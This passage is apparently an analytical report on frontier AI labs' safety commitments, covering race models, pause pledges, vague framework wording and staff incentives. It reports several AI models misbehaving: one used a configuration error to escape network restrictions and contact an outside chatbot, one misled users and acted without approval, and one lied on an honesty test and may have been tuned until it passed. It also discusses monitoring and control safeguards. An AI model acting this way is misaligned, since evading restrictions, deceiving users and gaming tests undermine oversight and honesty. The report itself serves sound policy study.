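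Hidden progress makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information was dangerous, but their teams can only use it to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a rival breaks an agreement. Publishing benchmark scores without any agreement resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, while letting inspectors confirm that everyone has kept to an agreed pace resembles Fudenberg and Koh's.

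Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab could achieve alone, using a model in which three identical labs divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety and customers. Each lab gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. In the main scenario, racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the month if the aim were to maximise the labs' joint value. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

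| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows almost completely | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three slow, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three slow with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. When he starts from 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Comparing the rows is more useful than relying on any single figure. Near-total restraint by one lab achieves 27% of what it would achieve if it bound every lab, and less than a one-year delay shared by all three. Gan also finds that labs offset part of any safety gain by doing more capability research. When he raises the share of computing power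 that every lab devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the racing labs devote 75% to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls only to 54%.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether competitors could hold each other to a promise. In their model, pairs of teams race for a large prize, and successful strategies spread by imitation. A team that skips safety steps uses fewer resources and moves faster, but if it wins, it may lose everything in an accident. When skipping makes a team 1.5 times as fast, private and collective interests conflict if the accident risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams choose safety anyway, and below it, they gain more on average by taking the risk.

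Before each race, a team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both teams accept. If a team then breaks it, either the other team, at some loss to itself, or an institution punishes the breach by slowing the offender down. Teams that openly refuse to commit face no sanction, but committed teams don't restrain themselves when racing them. This arrangement reduces unsafe conduct in the conflict zone compared with punishment alone, and leaves teams free to take risks where the danger is low. When punishment hurts the punisher as much as the offender, some teams commit and then cheat.

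The model supports voluntary commitments only if somebody can detect and punish a breach, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not provide for. It also counts only the developers' losses. If an accident would kill outsiders, a race that is "low risk" for the competitors might still need a rule. In that case, a lab that openly refuses to make a commitment would be as dangerous as one that makes one and breaks it.

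### Developers and the companies that build on them

Restraint can also weaken along the supply chain. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a developer invests in a general model's safety and performance, then a specialist company, such as one serving hospitals, improves the model and sells it. The two share the revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without regulation the developer provides 6 units of safety and the specialist adds 4. A law then requires the specialist's final product to have at least 9. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 9 regardless of the model's initial safety, so the developer provides only 3. The specialist adds only the 6 needed to comply, so the product has 9 units of safety instead of the 10 it had before the law.

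In this model, safety rules backfire only when the required minimum is no higher than the level of safety the market would have reached anyway. Rules on developers alone do not backfire. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will leave the work to it.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfiring. He models one AI provider selling to several competing companies, which suffer losses when the model gives toxic or unqualified answers. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit to its customers. In his model, minimum standards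 for the provider or the companies never reduce safety investment, though strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model, which makes simpler assumptions about costs and leaves out competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's result counters the idea that competition always erodes safety. Customers notice when a chatbot stops giving bad legal advice, so they reward the improvement. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which customers cannot judge from experience and which fall mostly on other people. He also does not model a race between developers.

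### An AI race with human players

All these models make assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

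The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern came from later, exploratory analysis. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next.

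The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Only the player who took the risk could be harmed, so the experiment cannot show how people weigh competition against harm to others. It does support using a rival's last visible move to predict what a player will do, as does the earlier work on conditional cooperation.

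### Pause pledges and their retreat

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework of September 2023, committed the company to restraint almost regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities grew faster than it could put the required protections in place. The policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a catastrophe.

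Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

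OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made parts of their safety frameworks conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI's original 2023 framework barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after protections were applied. In April 2025, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month provided for stopping development of a model that reached a "critical" risk threshold.

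Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that its reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Even so, the change they object to is real, and the companies made it before they had to act on their promises.

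In Gan's main scenario, one lab's restraint reduces the risk from 75% to 57%, so the companies' claim that a lone pause achieves nothing is too strong. Their defence does follow from the race models, however, and Gan assumes that all labs are identical. If the lab that pauses is the most careful one, its pause removes less danger, and if it also does the best safety research, the others may learn less. In his model, whether rivals slow down or speed up in response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company would be worth without it.

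The problem with the argument is that every lab can use it. Most leaders presumably think their own company is more careful than its competitors, and a rule of pausing only with a clear lead stops nobody in a close race. In the six-lab example, the most damaging departure was by the lab that would have complied even if no other lab did. Anthropic's change resembles that departure, but it did not start the sequence, because the other companies' conditions were already in place. A forecaster should now treat a pause as unlikely when a lab has a close rival that is not pausing, unless the lab has another reason to stop.

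### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped valuable work that year. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most advanced systems after a model used a configuration error to get around network restrictions and contact an outside chatbot. TechCentral.ie reported that the company would resume only once it had a permanent fix.

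OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without their approval.

Technical need largely explains the training pauses. A company that cannot keep its models inside a test environment risks damage to its own systems as well as other people's, so it has good reason to repair the environment before continuing. OpenAI tied the end of its September halt to a repair, as this explanation predicts. Concern for the public would also lead a company to pause, but because technical need would too, the pauses provide little evidence of that concern.

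OpenAI's legal risk had grown by the autumn. California had opened its investigation of the company, and TechCentral.ie reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court for a preliminary injunction, arguing that AI development should not continue without better safeguards. Releasing a model with known faults would have given both states new evidence. Legal risk explains the August pause less well, because the pause came before California's subpoena, although OpenAI's lawyers could already have expected trouble.

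Reputation is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's decision to shelve the release. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models customers who use press reports to decide whether to adopt a product. If every customer follows reports that are right 80% of the time, a safe product wins 80% of the possible sales and an unsafe one wins 20%. Making the product safe is then worthwhile if it costs less than 60% of the value of all possible sales. If the reports are right only 60% of the time, that threshold drops to 20%. Customers would soon have noticed an assistant that deceived them or acted without permission, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. They would be much less likely to notice that a model had made it easier to design a biological weapon.

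Shelving the release was probably the costliest of these decisions, but GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, which reduced the loss. None of the four cases separates concern for others from other motives. Much stronger evidence of such concern would be a lab withholding a model that worked well for customers when no regulator was investigating and a rival was about to release something similar.

### Calls to slow down together

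In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

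A conditional cooperator would make this kind of proposal, since it asks for restraint only if others accept it too, but so would a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. Critics add that government limits could protect the leading firms and their profits from newcomers. The forecast depends on the motive. A sincere conditional cooperator should welcome inspection and a specific limit, while a company seeking only credit should prefer general statements. A company seeking protection should favour rules that burden smaller rivals most.

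The leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed slowing down. The White House Accord, which the four companies signed later that month, was an early opportunity to commit to this, but it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord, and that even a voluntary pledge on speed would fail because each lab would benefit from breaking it.

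Competition law may have discouraged the companies from going further. Regulators distrust rivals who meet to restrict what they produce, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests that the law could treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A binding limit would also need a way to verify how each lab uses its computing power, since a company that secretly sped up would gain on those that complied. Statements of support from the labs' leaders should make joint restraint seem only slightly more likely until the labs accept a measurable limit and let someone check it.

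## How vague wording and discretion let a promise be met on paper

Nobody can check whether a company kept a promise unless the wording specifies what would break it. A promise to test a model "appropriately" lets the company decide what counts as appropriate, often just when testing has become expensive. The company may then do what suits it and sincerely believe it kept its word.

### Convenient readings

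Unclear facts or rules give people who want to think well of themselves the freedom to act selfishly. Economists call this freedom "moral wiggle room", a phrase from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In the paper's basic game, a student chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. Of these students, 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, the student still chose between $6 and $5, but chance decided which option gave the stranger $1 and which gave $5. The student could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. Among students whose hidden payoffs matched the basic game, only 38% chose the equal split.

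Someone who cared about the stranger would have clicked, so the drop from 74% to 38% suggests that many people in the basic game were generous because they did not want to look selfish, even to themselves.

Each of those percentages comes from fewer than 20 students, but later studies found the same tendency. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences. Some of the pattern reflects differences between people, since those who chose to look were more generous than those who were told automatically.

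Self-interest also affects how people read evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated as the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. When they learned their side before reading the case file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they read the file first. By analogy, a company would probably interpret its own policy more fairly if it decided what the policy meant before it knew which model the policy would delay.

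A company has lawyers and committees that might correct such a bias or help justify it, so these experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in an AI lab. Some evidence from inside one comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several AI companies of breaking their policies.

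Vague wording also weakens the threat of a penalty. Let v be the chance that a regulator, a court or the public agrees that what the company did was a breach, once they know about it. The expected penalty is then pvF instead of pF. In the earlier example, the reasons to comply added up to $11 million, of which $4 million was the expected penalty, and the delay cost $10 million. If v is 50%, the expected penalty falls to $2 million and the total to $9 million, so the forecast changes to a breach. The total falls further if the wording lets the company's leaders feel they have been honest, because that lowers a.

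### Where the discretion sits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a detailed policy can leave the main decisions open. Its "High" threshold for hacking covers, among other things, a model that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI sets scores in advance on automated tests, but whether a model has reached the threshold also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what protections the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

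The company can also change the text. OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to it, and the company publishes its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it, so up to a month may pass before outsiders learn that a promise has been weakened.

Discretion can make a company more cautious than its rules require. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company treated this coding model as High in hacking ability without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that level of ability. A rule requiring proof would have allowed OpenAI to apply weaker protections.

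*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

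| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in the last row. Companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, while some methods for measuring AI risk do not exist yet. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

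Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most scored near zero on plans for discovering risks not yet identified. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer mostly described open research problems. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

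The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a low score does not predict that a company will break its promises. A company whose framework scored 8% has made few promises that anyone could show it had broken. Aviation is also a demanding comparison, since airlines and their regulators have had decades to learn from accidents. The evaluation is more useful for estimating v, because a forecaster can see which promises are clear enough for an outsider to show that they were broken.

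Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached similar conclusions about nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade, a B-, and recommended that the company replace qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. They urged OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold and to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model.

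Removing leadership's power to override the advisory group would help only if the group were independent of leadership. OpenAI describes the group as made up of company leaders, so its members may feel the same commercial pressure. The index's seven reviewers also had discretion over how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

### A law that enforces the company's own words

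California's SB 53 gives these wording choices legal consequences. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also may not make misleading statements about their compliance. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

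A company reduces its risk under such a law by promising less. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a new compliance document, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied. OpenAI also has two documents. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond legal requirements.

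A company may publish a minimal legal document in good faith. Lawyers routinely advise clients to promise only what they are sure to deliver, and a voluntary policy can be more ambitious when a mistake in it does not lead to a fine. But a forecaster has to check which document contains a promise before assuming SB 53 makes the promise enforceable.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. For a model with High hacking ability, the safeguards column of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting these safeguards in place.

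OpenAI replied that it intended the requirement to apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't include this condition, though the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, contains the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the system card that accompanied the release, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

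Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the text was ambiguous. Encode's president was one of the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, so these critics are not entirely independent of one another. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

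On the critics' reading, the question is whether the safeguards met the High standard. OpenAI had been monitoring the model's internal use, but it acknowledged that this monitoring reviewed activity after it happened and would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. OpenAI's own reading makes the question whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that the model did not, but acknowledged having no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

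This resembles the hidden-payoff game in that OpenAI's duty depended on a fact it had not firmly established. But the students in the game could learn the truth with a free click, whereas a reliable test of autonomy is hard to build, and OpenAI said it was working on one. The missing test is therefore weak evidence of deliberate ignorance.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

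### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next allegation, in September, relied on the newer document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework covers four risks: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For three of them, it describes tiers numbered 1 to 3. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report, the Midas Project found no tiers in the published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

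OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach, and it regards the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements.

The text supports both sides. OpenAI says in it that the "results of our systemic risk assessment" go into a report on each model, and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so a reader could reasonably expect the report to include the tier. But OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and never expressly promises to publish a model's tier number. A company could also assign tiers internally and leave them out of its reports, which would raise a different legal question from failing to assign them.

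For hacking, the omission may matter little, because the top tier in the newer framework is worded almost the same as the "Critical" level in the older one, and OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so readers cannot infer that tier from an older rating. Capital reports that OpenAI's document on Astra discusses human control and describes a system for detecting misaligned behaviour as it happens. Without a tier, though, outsiders cannot tell whether those protections match the risk level OpenAI assigned, if it assigned one.

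California was already monitoring the industry's compliance with state law when it served its subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state had announced no finding on either SB 53 allegation when it sued OpenAI in November under other laws. Until a court or regulator interprets the duty, a forecaster should treat both allegations as disputes, not as proven breaches.

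### What precision costs

Precise promises avoid some of these arguments. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, raising its score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A requirement to publish new evaluations after any 20-point rise on that test would have avoided debate over the word "material".

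But a company can also meet a numerical limit without meeting its purpose. In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. That result might reflect real improvement, or xAI might have adjusted the model until it passed. The numerical limit made the first case easy to notice, but the promise did not make clear which models it covered.

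Numerical thresholds also become outdated. OpenAI introduced a new hacking test in April 2025, and by July it had revised another set of hacking challenges, partly because some of the tasks had become trivial. A threshold tied to the old set would have needed rewriting within months. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of detailed requirements by arguing that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle on the best standard. He may be right about lawmakers, but someone other than the developer could update the standard. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules companies follow and a federal regulator oversees the board.

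Companies may refuse to sign a promise that is both precise and expensive to keep. Most would find it easier to accept a vague promise first and make it stricter later, and even a vague promise gives staff and journalists something to ask about. But the stricter version may never come. Developers do not always prefer weaker obligations, though. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53.

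### A vague commitment rewritten

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". OpenAI decides whether the promise applies, whether outside testing is feasible and how much is enough. The table uses illustrative numbers to show one way to make the promise checkable.

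| Question | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | If OpenAI decides that deeper testing is warranted | To every model that scores 60% or more on a named test, or 10 points more than the company's last release |
| Who tests? | Third parties | Two organisations from a list published in January each year |
| How much access do they get? | Not specified | At least 20 working days each with the final version, including a copy without safeguards |
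| What has to wait? | Nothing specified | Any release to customers, and use by more than 500 staff, until both have reported to the board's safety committee |
| What if no tester is free? | Testing may not be "available and feasible" | The release can go ahead with one tester after a 30-day search, and the company announces this the same day |
| Who can make an exception? | Leadership takes the final decision | Only the board's safety committee, which publishes its reasons before the release |
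| How can the text change? | The company updates it | With 90 days' notice, and never for a model already in training |

The testers would know whether they had received their 20 days, and anyone could compare the release date with the date of their reports. Under the wording in the last row, the company must decide what its promise means before it knows how a particular model will perform, but it can still replace an outdated test for future models.

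Twenty working days (four weeks) would cost the company about $13.3 million at the worked example's rate, while its reasons to comply are worth only $11 million. If the testers' records raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, the expected penalty would rise from $4 million to $12 million, and the reasons to comply would be worth $19 million in total. This assumes that everyone agreed on what counted as a breach. The company would then probably keep the promise if it signed, but it could avoid the cost by refusing to sign.

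The rewritten version still has two gaps. A developer could train a model to score 59% on the named test even though the model is still dangerous in ways the test does not measure, or could choose the two least demanding organisations on the list. To close the first gap, the safety committee would need the power to require testing of a model that scores below the threshold. This brings back some discretion, but only to be more cautious. Letting someone else choose the testers would close the second gap.

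## How staff motives turn into company behaviour

A board committee can insist on outside testing only if the engineers who run the first test report the score honestly and their managers pass it on. The experiments with dice and public goods suggest that many people would do so, at least when little money is at stake. But a company staffed by such people can still break its promises, because teams, managers and the pay system limit how much each person's motives affect its decisions.

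### Individuals and groups

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments that compared individuals with groups. Groups that had to agree on one choice usually acted more like a purely self-interested player than individuals did. In trust games, including one with German students, players sent money to a partner who could return some of it, and groups sent less than individuals did.

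Better reasoning explains part of the difference, since groups also make fewer mistakes on problems with a correct answer. A leadership team may therefore estimate the expected penalty for a breach more accurately than one executive would, while giving less weight to harm and honesty. But groups are not always more selfish. In experiments where players decided how to divide money with a stranger, Cason and Mui (1997) found that the more generous member of a pair tended to sway its decision. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2009) used the same kind of task with teams of three and found that the most selfish member had the most influence.

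In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Kocher, Schudy and Spantig found that people lied about a die roll much more often after discussing it in a group than when they decided alone. This happened even when one member's lie earned the others nothing. Group members gave more arguments for lying than for honesty, and came to see honesty as less of a norm.

These groups were strangers who met for a short session. They had no professional standards to follow and no colleague whose job was to object. A forecaster should still expect a team that drafts a test report together to be somewhat less honest than people who roll the die alone.

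### Selection, shares, responsibility and deadlines

People's views about AI affect whether they join AI companies and whether they stay. Those who think that building powerful AI is reckless seldom apply, and employees who come to think so may leave. Suppose that 40 of a lab's 100 engineers would refuse to sign a misleading safety report. If 20 of them resign and a quarter of their replacements would refuse, the number falls to 25. Selection can also favour caution, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and recruited people who shared their concerns.

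Many AI staff receive part of their pay in shares, so their wealth depends on the company's value. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. A safety delay that costs the company $10 million reduces the value of her shares by about $40, so she has almost no financial reason to oppose it. If exposing a breach caused a scandal that cut the company's value by 5%, she would lose $200,000. Her shares therefore give her a much stronger financial reason to keep quiet about a breach than to oppose a short delay.

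A company can increase that pressure through its contracts. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same year.

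Divided responsibility can keep people silent even when they all want the problem fixed. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose that n people notice a fault, each gains b if anyone reports it, and whoever reports it pays a personal cost k, which is smaller than b. Each would prefer somebody else to do it. If they all reason alike and cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody reports is

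(k/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the result when reporting costs a fifth of what each person gains from having the fault fixed.

| People who notice | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the game in a laboratory and found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, which contradicts the theory. Extra witnesses may therefore help, though less than a manager would expect from simply counting them.

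Making one person responsible for acting on a fault avoids the problem, but few safety frameworks give this responsibility to someone senior. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for describing an executive risk officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a similar role. The other eight companies scored 0%.

Deadlines can also stop well-meaning people from acting. In a small experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), 40 theology students came across a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told they were late. An engineer who finds an odd result the night before a launch may be in a similar position, although she has colleagues to consult and a professional duty to look into it.

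### Five ways to resist a breach

Employees who think their company is about to break a safety promise have five main options.

| Option | Cost to the employee | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to do the work | A poor review, a transfer or dismissal | Skills or a signature that the company cannot quickly replace |
| Reporting inside | Time and a manager's goodwill | A recipient who can stop the work and has to reply |
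| Reporting outside | Possibly a job, a career and legal fees | Solid evidence, legal protection and a recipient with power over the company |
| Leaving | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside | Public attention, or enough departures to slow the work |
| Acting together | Time, and some risk of retaliation | Many participants and a demand that somebody can meet |

Collective action has worked at technology companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the promise did not last. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that reversed their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

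Staff can also use this power against oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The employees may have believed that the board had acted badly, but many also had shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI could not have replaced them.

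In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development and give safety research time to catch up, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the letter is better evidence of how many employees were worried than of how much they would give up. No single employer could have granted the request, because it depended on governments and rival companies. The heads of several labs endorsed a slower pace in September, but only after one researcher's resignation had drawn far more attention than the letter.

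### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI systems and gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He gave up money by leaving, although he kept his OpenAI shares.

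Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. He did not accuse the company of breaking a promise. His resignation is evidence about the pressure on its future decisions, but only weak evidence about its past compliance.

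Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this but stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Two people with similar beliefs about the danger made opposite choices, so a forecaster cannot infer that staff who stay are unconcerned.

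David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture "broken" and wrote that it was not taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

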